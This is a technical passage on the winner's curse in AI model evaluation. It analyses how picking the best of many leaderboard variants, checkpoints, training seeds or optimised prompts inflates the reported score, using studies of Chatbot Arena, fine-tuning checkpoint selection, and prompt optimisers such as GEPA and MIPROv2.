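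Like a bidder in an auction, a reader who picks the top model on a leaderboard should estimate its quality given that its score was the highest, and should discount the score more when more candidates competed. Bidders also subtract a profit margin, but a reader shouldn't, because a reader makes no bid. The same is true of a laboratory picking among its own checkpoints. In the four-bidder auction, the bidders subtracted 10 points, 6 to correct for having come first and 4 for profit, so a reader who subtracted all 10 would end up 4 points too low.

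### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena (now called Arena), turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a model's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400)).

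A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51.4%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had privately tested many variants of a model before releasing one. Companies could withdraw variants that scored badly without the public ever seeing the scores. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 comparisons from the site, asking the anonymous models who they were. Shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and 16 more on a separate one for images. Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. These counts are approximate because a model can misstate its maker and the researchers couldn't identify 14 of the models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models, and they began the study after noticing that one of these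 appeared in few votes.

LMArena denies favouring large companies. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any company may test as many variants as capacity allows. It had helped Cohere test nine variants. Private testing was common, since LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests alongside just over 400 public models.

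Singh and colleagues simulated the effect for variants whose true scores average 1200. Testing 20 and keeping the best raised the published score by about 50 points. A summary box in the paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants, which doesn't match the text and may be left over from an earlier version. In a second simulation, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because its developer could test several variants, while the stronger family's developer submitted only one.

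They also tried this on the real site. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena correctly objects that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlap, but ordinary noise is what produces the winner's curse. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each copy. Two identical copies should therefore differ by about 12 points on average, and a developer who keeps the higher score gains about 6 points by luck. The 38-point gap between the larger models is about 2.2 times its standard error, so some of it is probably real. But Singh and colleagues describe these scores as the "extreme ends" of what the two versions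 obtained, so selection may have inflated this gap too.

The paper's other complaints concern problems that no winner's curse correction can fix:

- Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.
- Such data help. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate against a fixed rival rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. Its score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replies that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show what human voters would prefer.
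- The site had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it listed only 47 as retired. In simulations, removing models while the mix of prompts changed put the remaining ones in the wrong order.

### How much of the gain is luck

LMArena's best argument is about the size of the effect. The mathematics is in an unsigned note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. The note probably comes from the same team as LMArena's main reply, which also appears on Arena's current site, because it makes the same points and mentions an experiment "we ran" with Arena data.

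According to the note, luck raises the best of M scores by C·√(log M / n), where n is the number of votes per variant and C is a constant. With at most 50 variants and at least 3,000 votes each, the square root is at most 0.036, which the note describes as tiny.

Whether the luck is tiny depends on C. Singh and colleagues put the standard error of a score at 347.4/√n, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. For M identical variants, they multiply this by √(2 ln M), which makes C about 491 and the luck 17.7 points for 50 variants. But √(2 ln M) overstates the expected maximum. The exact multiplier, κ₅₀ = 2.25, gives 14.3 points, and LMArena's simulation gave about 11. So the two sides nearly agree on how much luck identical variants produce.

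Singh and colleagues disagree with LMArena about variants whose true scores differ. They calculate that if those scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, keeping the best of 50 variants raises the score by about 56 points. They call the whole rise selection bias and note that more votes wouldn't remove it. LMArena replies that the 20-point standard deviation is arbitrary, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

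The normal model separates the two parts. The table gives the average rise, in Arena points, above the variants' mean true score when each variant receives 3,000 votes.

| Variants tested | Identical variants: luck | True spread of 20 points: total rise | Real gain | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.4 | 17.8 | 16.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 32.3 | 29.3 | 3.0 |
| 27 | 12.7 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 14.3 | 47.2 | 42.9 | 4.3 |

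If the true spread is 20 points, about 91% of the rise is real. LMArena is right on this point, because picking a better variant raises the true score as well as the measured one. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual spread. The two versions of Aya-Vision-32B suggest about 24 points, but one pair is very weak evidence.

A real gain in Arena score may still be worth little to a user. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, observes that voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a particular length. The Llama 4 release disappointed people because Meta's high-scoring entry wasn't the model it released. In a statement Willison quoted, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to suit human preferences.

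### Fresh votes and the new rules

LMArena also argues that the luck fades as new visitors vote on the released model. If the site pools old and new votes, the remaining inflation is proportional to the private test's share of all votes. Suppose a company tests 27 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. The winner starts 12.7 points too high. After 2,000 fresh votes it is still 7.6 points too high, and after 27,000 it is 1.3 points too high. A score based only on the fresh votes would have no inflation, though with 2,000 votes its standard error would be 7.8 points.

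In its reply, LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if the company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The rules have since changed in several ways:

- LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* explicitly allows every company to test multiple variants, and promises a public list of retired models from June 15, 2025.
- Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, calls the score of any model that had an anonymous test "preliminary" until it has "enough fresh votes" after release. This covers more models than the original promise but gives no number.
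- The same rules require a company that shows a model early on the site to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ.
- Once Arena starts testing a public model, the company can't stop the test, and Arena will publish the score. A company can still withdraw an unreleased variant.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which appears to be a newer version, keeps these rules. Neither version caps the number of variants or requires anyone to publish that number. Both let a model onto the leaderboard with as few as 1,000 votes, although Arena usually waits for more. At 1,000 votes, the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high.

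### When the number of attempts is secret

In its first response to the paper, which Willison quotes, LMArena said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. This doesn't prevent the problem if the company releases whichever variant scored highest.

A reader who sees a score of 1320 from 3,000 votes can't tell how much to subtract without knowing how many variants the company tested. The correction is zero if it tested one and 12.7 points if it tested 27 identical ones. Knowing how many models are on the leaderboard doesn't help much either. If ten companies each enter their only variant, all ten models are equally good, and each gets 3,000 votes, the top score is 9.8 points too high on average. If each company instead enters the best of 20 identical variants, the top score is the best of 200 and is 17.4 points too high on average. The reader sees ten scores in both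 cases, and resampling the public results doesn't reveal the difference.

Bidders face a similar problem when they don't know how many rivals have estimated a lease's value. They can estimate that number from who bid on neighbouring tracts, as Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter did, and their profit margin absorbs some of the error. A leaderboard reader has no such margin, so a mistake about the number of attempts directly affects the corrected score.

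Genetic studies avoid most of this problem because they report how many SNPs they tested, and the usual threshold corrects for a million tests, but only within one scan. Suppose a team scans twenty unrelated traits that no SNP affects, and publishes only a trait with a significant hit. Each scan has a 5% chance of producing a hit, so the team has a 64% chance of finding something to publish. A reader who knows about only one scan will take that hit far too seriously.

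Secret attempts also give rival companies a reason to test more variants. If one company tests 27 variants, a second tests one, and all 28 are equally good, the first company has a 27-in-28 chance of getting the highest score. The second can restore even odds by testing 27 as well, but then both companies publish scores that are 12.7 points too high on average.

### Changing the incentives

Singh and colleagues recommend five changes. Arena should publish every score, including those of private variants, and set a public limit on private testing, for example three variants at a time. It should also retire proprietary and open models at equal rates, choose the model comparisons that most reduce uncertainty, and list every model it removes. They also want companies to disclose how many variants they tested before each launch. The first two changes are the most relevant to the winner's curse.

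Publishing every score is more useful than publishing the count alone. For 27 variants, the right discount is 12.7 points if their true scores are identical and 3.8 if their true scores have a spread of 20. A reader who sees all the scores can tell these cases apart, because the differences between variants are mostly noise if the published scores have a spread of about 6 points and mostly real if the spread is about 21. Willison asks for both the count and the losing scores. Disclosure should also discourage repeated testing, since the company's weaker variants would appear beside the winner.

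Arena can enforce disclosure because every private test runs on its site. The operator of a benchmark with public questions can't, because anyone can run it on their own computers as often as they like. Tests on other data don't inflate a company's Arena score, even if the company uses them to choose the one variant it enters.

A limit of three variants would reduce the luck from 12.7 points to 5.4 if the variants are identical. But if their true scores have a spread of 20 points, the limit removes only about 2 points of luck and gives up 22 points of real gain. Fresh votes would remove the luck without giving up that gain. The main argument for a limit is therefore fairness, because each private variant also gives its developer more data from the site's users.

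Some researchers propose hiding the test. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which an evaluator announces how it will choose tasks before a developer decides what to train for. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list, the developer has no reason to improve on anything else. If it draws one task at random from a hidden list, the developer does best by improving on every task it thinks might be on the list, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is. Those tasks can include ones the evaluator doesn't know about.

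A score on one task is very noisy, so the evaluator may want to draw k tasks in each round. The variance of the score falls roughly as σ²/k, where σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks. But the developer also learns more about the hidden list. After t rounds, the upper bound on the resulting loss has reached a fraction

kt / (kt + F)

of its maximum, where F is the number of possible tasks. With 400 tasks and ten rounds, this is 17% for k = 8 and 44% for k = 32. Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator can counter the leak by continually adding tasks in areas it had neglected. In their simulation, based on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the loss kept growing without such updates. With updates, it peaked and then fell.

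This remedy affects what developers train for but not how often they submit, and it can make the winner's curse worse. Suppose σ is 20 percentage points and each submission gets its own random draw of eight tasks. The standard error is then about 7 percentage points. A developer who submits the same model ten times and keeps the best result gains about 11 percentage points by luck. The evaluator should therefore use the same draw for every model in a round and accept one submission from each developer.

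*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong et al.) proposes keeping a benchmark's questions private while publishing what it measures and the evidence that it does so. This helps prevent training on the test, but it doesn't stop developers from choosing the best of many private results. They did this on Chatbot Arena, even though its prompts come from visitors and can't be seen in advance. The paper also proposes keeping the rules for reporting scores private. That seems backwards for addressing the winner's curse, because readers need those rules to know how a company chose the score it published.

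### What a buyer should discount

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two models. Model A scores 1320, and its maker discloses that it was the best of 27 private variants. Model B scores 1312 and was its maker's only entry. Each score comes from 3,000 votes, and all of A's votes were cast during the private test.

| | A's variants were identical | A's variants had a true spread of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
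| Discount for A | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Corrected score of A | 1307 | 1316 |
| Score of B | 1312 | 1312 |

Other things being equal, the buyer should prefer B in the first case and A in the second. This ignores the ranking bias from comparing many public models, which affects both scores. If A's maker publishes all 27 scores, the buyer can estimate which case is closer to the truth. If A has also collected 9,000 votes since its release and still scores 1320, its discount is at most about 3 points and A stays ahead in both cases.

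If A's maker discloses nothing, the buyer can make a pessimistic guess at how many variants the maker tested and check whether A's lead is larger than the inflation they would cause. Fifty identical variants would inflate A's score by 14.3 points on average, so an 8-point lead might be entirely luck. A 20-point lead is larger than that inflation, but if each variant had only 1,000 votes, the inflation would be 25 points and could account for the whole lead.

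Even if the 8-point lead is real, voters would prefer A's answer only 51.2% of the time. The buyer would need about 15,000 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, so it makes more sense to treat the two models as tied and compare their prices. Testing both models on a few hundred of the buyer's own tasks can still reveal a large difference in how well they do those tasks, which neither company has used to choose its entry.

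## Choosing among checkpoints and training runs

Checkpoints from one training run have correlated true accuracies and correlated errors. For example, a checkpoint saved at step 225 has nearly the same weights as one saved at step 200, so their true accuracies are close and they tend to miss the same questions. Separately trained models also have correlated errors because they answer the same questions, though the correlation is usually weaker.

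Suppose K equally good checkpoints each have a standard error of e, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Each error then has a shared part, with variance ρe², and a separate part, with variance (1 − ρ)e². Only the separate parts help a checkpoint win, so only they inflate the winner's score:

expected inflation = √(1 − ρ) · e · κ_K.

For sixteen checkpoints on 500 questions, a correlation of 0.8 cuts the inflation from 3.6 percentage points (pp) to 1.6.

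A developer can estimate ρ from d, the share of questions that only one of two checkpoints answers correctly. If both have an accuracy of p, ρ is 1 − d/[2p(1 − p)]. Two checkpoints with 70% accuracy would differ on 42% of questions if their errors were independent, but on only 8.4%, or 42 questions out of 500, if ρ were 0.8.

Errors are more correlated between neighbouring checkpoints than between distant ones, so a single ρ is a simplification. But de la Pena and colleagues show that when candidates are equally good and their errors are normally distributed, quadrupling the number of questions halves the inflation, whatever the pattern of correlation.

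Correlated true scores reduce the spread s within the pool, so more of the winner's lead is luck but a wrong choice costs less.

### Shared questions and separate questions

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured how much it helps to give every candidate the same questions. With a budget of 64 MMLU-Pro questions, they compared eight configurations of one 7-billion-parameter model, which differed in sampling temperature, worked examples in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the top score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 3.1 pp on average. When each answered its own eight questions, the excess was 18.9 pp. Sharing questions also reduced regret from 2.5 pp to 0.4 pp.

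Correlation explains only part of this difference. When configurations share questions, each one answers eight times as many questions, which alone cuts the standard error by a factor of 2.8. The remaining factor of about 2.2 comes from the shared errors and from real differences between configurations, which matter more when there is less noise. Sharing saves questions but uses more compute, because it takes 512 answers instead of 64.

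Viakhirev and colleagues also prove limits on the inflation that don't assume normal errors. If no two candidates have negatively correlated errors, the inflation is at most (K − 1)/K times the square root of the summed error variances. For the sixteen checkpoints this limit is 7.7 pp, nearly five times the 1.6 pp that the normal model gives with ρ = 0.8. In their tests with shared questions, the largest error in the pool typically averaged 37% of the limit, so subtracting the limit would correct far too much. In one of their nine pools, some candidates' errors were negatively correlated, so developers should check for this in their own data.

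### When many hits are one signal

Geneticists call the correlation between nearby SNPs linkage disequilibrium. If one SNP affects a trait, the SNPs around it are also associated with the trait, and chance errors that exaggerate one of these associations exaggerate the neighbouring ones too. To imitate this, Forde and colleagues simulated blocks of 100 SNPs in which adjacent SNPs had a correlation of about 0.98.

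Such clusters caused the corrections to fail in the first half of the diabetes data, where 31 hits came from only a couple of signals. Similarly, in one half of the body mass index data, every SNP with a z-score above 15 showed a larger effect when retested, but all of them belonged to a single signal. Someone counting SNPs might conclude that selection had made the estimates too low, when chance had lowered the estimates for just one signal.

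Forde and colleagues then reran the corrections with one SNP per signal. Most of the corrections were now more accurate than the raw estimates on the diabetes data, but too few SNPs were left for this to be strong evidence.

A developer can make the same mistake with checkpoints by treating high scores at checkpoints 9 to 13 as confirming one another. One lucky set of questions can raise all five scores, so the developer needs new questions to find out whether that stretch of training was really better. Similarly, the rule of thumb that a correction needs about 30 independent winners would require 30 training runs, not 30 checkpoints.

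### The effective number of candidates

We can also describe a correlated pool by the number of independent candidates that would produce the same inflation. With ρ = 0.8, the sixteen checkpoints have an inflation of 0.79 standard errors. Two independent candidates would have 0.56 and three would have 0.85, so the inflation from the sixteen checkpoints is between that of two and three independent candidates.

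A common alternative is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. It gives 1.5 for the same sixteen checkpoints. For 100 checkpoints with ρ = 0.8, it gives only 1.6, while the inflation matches that of four or five independent candidates. A developer who used the participation ratio in the inflation formula would therefore correct too little.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) estimates the effective number of independent prompts in a pool from records of which questions each prompt got right. It tests two small language models on three text-classification tasks. The inflation in the best prompt's score grew with the number of prompts compared, reaching 8.8 percentage points in one task for the best of 100 prompts on 100 questions. Pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like about 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones, both when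 measured by the participation ratio and when inferred from the observed inflation.

Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the effective number of prompts was lower when a language model had written them from scratch. It was only 2 to 4 for every 100 such prompts, compared with 14 to 24 for every 100 that were handwritten or were paraphrases or mutations of existing prompts.

They also compared six ways of reporting the winner's score: no correction, a simple split of the questions, cross-fitting, a bootstrap, and two formulas, one based on the actual number of prompts and the other on the effective number. The formula using the actual number overcorrected so badly that it did worse than no correction. No method had a lower mean squared error than the formula using the effective number.

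Positive correlation between prompts reduces the bias, which is why the formula based on all the prompts overcorrects. The preprint incorrectly describes correlated pools as having more bias than independent ones. Its effective numbers are also hard to reconcile with the 8.8 pp. A score on 100 questions has a standard error of at most 5 pp, so even four independent prompts would produce an inflation of only about 5 pp. The effective numbers may come from the √(2 ln K) shortcut, which overstates the inflation when there are few candidates. If so, they work in the preprint's own formula but would be too small in the one with κ_K.

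### Luck in the questions, the answers, the judge and the seed

Resampling the questions captures only luck that varies from question to question. The table applies this to four sources of noise.

| Source of noise | Does resampling the questions capture it? | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions are in the test | Yes | Use more questions |
| Random sampling of the model's answers | Yes, if the luck is separate for each question | Average several answers per question |
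| The judge | Random slips, yes; a consistent preference for one style, no | Check a sample against trusted labels |
| The training seed, which sets the random starting point and the order of the data | No | Train more runs |

The test software can also change a whole set of scores. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that a search agent averaged 30.8% in one evaluation with 500 questions per dataset and 23.1% in another. Verma hadn't found the cause, but lists possibilities including different questions, a different tool description and different rules for extracting the answer.

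The seed counts as noise if the developer will retrain with a new one, but not if they will deploy the weights they already have. Suppose ten training runs differ only in their seeds. Their true accuracies average 70% with a standard deviation of 2 pp, and each score has an independent standard error of 2 pp. The highest-scoring run then scores 74.4% on average, but its true accuracy averages 72.2%. A developer who deploys that run's saved weights should expect 72.2%, because the weights keep the effect of the seed, while one who retrains with a new seed should expect 70%.

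The measured score is therefore 2.2 pp too high for the first developer and 4.4 pp too high for the second. A correction based on questions removes only 2.2 pp, so the second developer's score is still 2.2 pp too high. To predict what a recipe will produce next time, a developer should report the average over all the seeds, because that average involves no selection.

The difference can be large in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Verma found a standard deviation of about 5 pp between runs that differed only in their seeds. At that level, taking the best of three equally good runs adds 4.2 pp, enough to make one recipe look better than another that the developer ran once. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ between two recipes, a developer needs about

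n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2σ² / Δ²

runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With σ = 5 pp, that is 16 runs each for a difference of 5 pp, 44 for 3 pp and about 100 for 2 pp. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run as σ, because it doesn't measure how much a new seed would change the result.

### Keeping the last checkpoint

The simplest alternative to choosing a checkpoint is to keep the last one. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether choosing works better. Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on example answers. Their main collection has 75 completed runs in 24 configurations, using models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each run saved 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints. The median gap between a run's best and worst scores was 3.5 percentage points,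 so it seemed that choosing could help.

They compared three rules for choosing a checkpoint on validation questions:

- Accuracy picks the checkpoint with the most correct answers.
- Agreement finds the most common answer to each question among all the checkpoints, then picks the checkpoint that gives it most often. This needs no answer key.
- Validation loss picks the checkpoint that assigns the highest probability to the reference answers.

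They then scored the chosen checkpoints on separate test questions. To measure the value of more validation data, they kept the same runs and test questions and raised the number of validation questions from 32 to the full set. The mathematics analysis covered 60 runs, and its full set had 305 to 313 questions. For a second analysis, on commonsense questions, they trained 12 new runs, used up to 1,024 validation questions and fixed the whole procedure before training. The table shows average gains in test accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in the last column.

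| Rule and subject | From more validation data | Over validation loss | Over the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, mathematics | +0.32 | +0.71 | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) |
| Agreement, mathematics | +0.29 | +0.85 | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) |
| Accuracy, commonsense | +0.87 | +1.05 | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Agreement, commonsense | +0.27 | +1.08 | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |

The intervals in the first two columns are all above zero, while those in the last column all include it. Chang and colleagues therefore call the gains over the last checkpoint unresolved, and point out that this doesn't prove the rules equal. The intervals do suggest that any average gain in these settings is small, at most about 0.4 pp. In a third analysis, with 1,024 validation questions for grade-school mathematics, accuracy was 0.35 pp higher than at the last checkpoint. The interval ran from −0.36 to +1.34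 pp, so the gain there could be larger.

The checkpoint with the best accuracy on 32 mathematics validation questions was on average 0.31 pp worse than the last checkpoint, but the one chosen using the full validation set was about as good as the last. Choosing by validation loss gave a checkpoint about 0.7 pp worse than the last one regardless of the number of questions, so the errors came from using the wrong measure, not from noise.

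Chang and colleagues also measured the inflation directly. They split the test questions into halves, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half and scored it on both. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 pp on the half used to choose it but by only 0.05 pp on the other, so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck. Most of these runs used halves of about 659 questions. On a half that size, picking the best of eleven equally good checkpoints with accuracy near 70% would inflate its score by 2.8 pp if their errors were independent. The observed inflation is less than half of that, as expected when checkpoints share errors and differ somewhat in true accuracy.

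The last checkpoint has an advantage because it has had the most training. The model of equally good candidates omits this advantage, and so do all three rules. A developer could account for it by shrinking each score toward a smooth learning curve for the run, so that an early checkpoint would need a larger lead to win.

These results come from short fine-tuning runs on about 3,000 examples. The learning rate fell steadily to the end of each run, which probably favours the last checkpoint. In reinforcement learning, the last checkpoint can be a bad choice. Verma describes a run whose reward stayed at 0.50 while its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

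### Small tests and early stopping

Verma's search agent also shows how unreliable scores from a very small test can be. Verma first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions, but only 55.6% and 35.0% on 500 questions per dataset. Nearby checkpoints also changed rank, although the version of the training method that had looked best stayed ahead.

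With 36 questions, the standard error is about 8 pp, so these drops of 11.1 and 6.7 pp are 1.3 and 0.8 standard errors. Picking the best of three to seven equally good, independent candidates would produce drops of about that size. The winner's curse is therefore enough to explain them, but Verma's two larger evaluations disagree, so a change in the test could also have contributed.

Verma recommends 500 questions for choosing a checkpoint, because a single score near 50% then has a 95% margin of ±4.4 pp. But the choice depends on the difference between two checkpoints' scores, which has a margin of ±6.2 pp if their errors are independent and ±2.8 pp if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. To estimate that difference within ±4.4 pp, 500 questions are too few for candidates with unrelated errors and more than needed for neighbouring checkpoints tested on the same questions.

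Developers can also use the validation score to decide when to end training. With early stopping, they stop once the score hasn't improved for a set number of epochs (passes through the training data), then keep the best-scoring checkpoint. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared this with finishing the run and choosing a checkpoint afterwards. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a larger network on two image collections, but no language models.

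The study measured how far the chosen checkpoint's test score fell below the best in the whole run, as a percentage of that best score. On the tabular data, with standard cross-entropy loss and checkpoints chosen by validation accuracy, one run in twenty fell short by more than 10.4% when the choice was made after the run, and by more than 19.8% with early stopping. For macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, the figures were 17.1% and 43.4%.

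A likely reason is that a lucky early score is hard to beat, so training stops before better checkpoints exist. This could happen easily in these runs, which could last 20,000 epochs but stopped early after 20 epochs without improvement. Validation cross-entropy was a better guide for stopping by macro-F1, at 33.5%, but a worse one for choosing afterwards, at 31.2%. No guide was best in every setting. The gaps probably overstate the true losses, because the best test score of a long run is also subject to the winner's curse.

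### The run with the fewest failures

When developers choose the run with the fewest failures, such as harmful answers or crashes, the winner's curse works in the other direction and the lowest measured rate is too low. Suppose ten runs each have a true failure rate of 2%, and the developer tests each one on 500 prompts. Each run should fail about 10 times, but if the failures are independent, the best run has only 5.5 failures on average, a measured rate of 1.1%. A second test of that run on 500 new prompts would produce about 10 failures, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

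The error is smaller when runs fail on the same prompts. If half of each run's failures are on prompts that every run fails, the lowest measured failure rate averages about 1.4%.

The normal model gives 1.04% for the independent case, close to the exact figure of 1.10%, but it is inaccurate when failures are rarer. With a true rate of 0.4%, or two expected failures per run, the lowest measured rate averages about 0.05%, whereas the model predicts an average slightly below zero. There is also a 76% chance that at least one of the ten runs has no failures. The usual standard error for that run is zero, which would wrongly suggest that the developer knows its failure rate exactly.

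Viakhirev and colleagues found the same problem at the other end of the scale. They compared eight small networks that differed only in their random seeds and recognised about 98% of handwritten digits. When they tested each network on a separate set of eight images, the normal model predicted that the top score would be 7.6 pp above the best network's true accuracy. The real excess was 2.1 pp, because no score can exceed 100%.

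Exact binomial limits are better for rare failures. If a developer tests a single run on 500 prompts and sees no failures, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.6%. If that run is the best of ten, the developer can allow for the selection by dividing the 5% error rate by ten, which raises the limit to about 1.05%. This limit holds even if the runs' failures are correlated, but the developer has to count every run, including those abandoned early because they failed too often.

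## Prompt search that reuses one evaluation set

Software that searches for good prompts scores some prompts, uses those scores to write new ones, and tests the new ones on the same questions. This adaptive reuse violates the one-round inflation formula's assumption that the candidates don't depend on the scores. By contrast, a SNP is in the genome before anyone tests it, and an oil company bids on a lease once.

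Suppose 101 candidates answer 500 yes-or-no questions at random. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, and the best one scores about 55.6%, as the formula predicts. The developer then uses the scores to build one more candidate by reversing every answer from any candidate that scored below 50% and taking a majority vote of all 101. After the reversals, the voters match the answer key on about 51.8% of the questions on average, but the vote scores about 64% because these small chance advantages add up. On new questions, the vote would still score 50%. The formula predicts an inflation of 5.6 pp for 102 candidates, but the actual inflation is 14 pp.

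Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, devised an attack of this kind on machine learning competitions. A prompt optimiser can overfit the test questions in a similar way, without being designed to, if it keeps building on wording that happened to suit them.

### Loops that rewrite their own prompt

Hu and Tang measured how far this happens in practice. In their loops, a language model repeatedly improves its own instructions:

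1. The model reads its current prompt, a description of the task and four questions that it got wrong. It then writes four new prompts.
2. The program scores the new prompts on the selection set.
3. If the best new prompt scores higher than the current one (the incumbent), it replaces the incumbent. Otherwise the incumbent stays.

The loop runs for 20 rounds, usually on the same selection set. Luck in the incumbent's score shifts all four new prompts' measured gains together. Let c be the average of this shared error. The best new prompt's measured gain then exceeds its true gain by the one-round inflation plus c, where e in the one-round formula now covers only the errors that differ between the new prompts. c is zero with a fresh selection set but negative with a reused one, because the incumbent was selected partly because of luck on the same questions. How far c falls below zero depends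 on how much of that luck the new prompts inherit, which the model can't predict.

Hu and Tang therefore ran the loops and checked the results on 600 held-out questions. They fixed the design and hypotheses in writing before the first run. The main runs used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and started from a one-sentence prompt. The failed questions shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the selection set affected only which prompt won. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics). The table shows averages over eight runs, in percentage points.

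| Model and task | Inflation, 16 questions | Inflation, 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

When the selection set had 16 questions, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on it than on the held-out set. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, the search loops with 16 questions raised the selection-set score by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

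The inflation in these loops was still well below the worst case. A run tries up to 80 new prompts. If 80 prompts were independent and equally good, with accuracies near 50%, picking the best on 16 questions would inflate its score by about 30 pp. But most of the new prompts were worse than the incumbent, and rewrites of one prompt tend to miss the same questions, so the effective number of prompts was much smaller than 80.

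Larger selection sets improved the prompts themselves only on TREC. The difference on GSM8K was within the noise, and on Banking77 there was hardly any improvement to find. A run with 256 questions also needs sixteen times as many answers as a run with 16.

A one-sentence prompt is easy to improve, so Hu and Tang also started loops from a competent prompt, using the newer Qwen3.5-4B. With 16 questions, the measured gains averaged 14.8 pp on TREC and 11.7 pp on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2 pp. With 256 questions, the measured gains were 6.0 and 3.6 pp and the real ones 4.6 and 2.0 pp. A developer refining a good prompt on a small set may therefore see scores rise steadily even though the prompt isn't getting better.

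### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang found the same problem in two widely available prompt optimisers. GEPA uses a language model to analyse failures in small batches of training questions and write new prompts. It scores the promising prompts on the same validation set throughout the run and returns the one with the highest score. MIPROv2 first writes a fixed set of instructions, then searches among them using validation scores. The table compares the gain in validation score with the gain on the 600 held-out questions, in percentage points. Each GEPA run was limited to 1,000 scored answers.

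| Optimiser and task | Measured, 16 questions | Real, 16 questions | Measured, 256 questions | Real, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

On TREC with 16 questions, GEPA's measured gain was 19.6 pp too high. The final prompt's score was inflated by 14.1 pp, and the starting prompt happened to score 5.5 pp too low on those 16 questions. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so these figures cast doubt on the validation scores a user sees, not on the published results.

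A larger validation set didn't increase GEPA's real gains, probably because it left less of the budget for search. With 256 questions, GEPA had found only about three prompts after using 1,000 answers, and it had made a tenth as many attempts to write new ones as with 16 questions. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same instructions whatever the size of the validation set, so the larger set could only improve the choice, and on TREC it nearly doubled the real gain.

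The one-round formula also fitted GEPA poorly. Where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicted from the number of prompts in the pool. GEPA writes new prompts from earlier ones that did well on the same validation set, and this adaptive reuse should produce some extra inflation.

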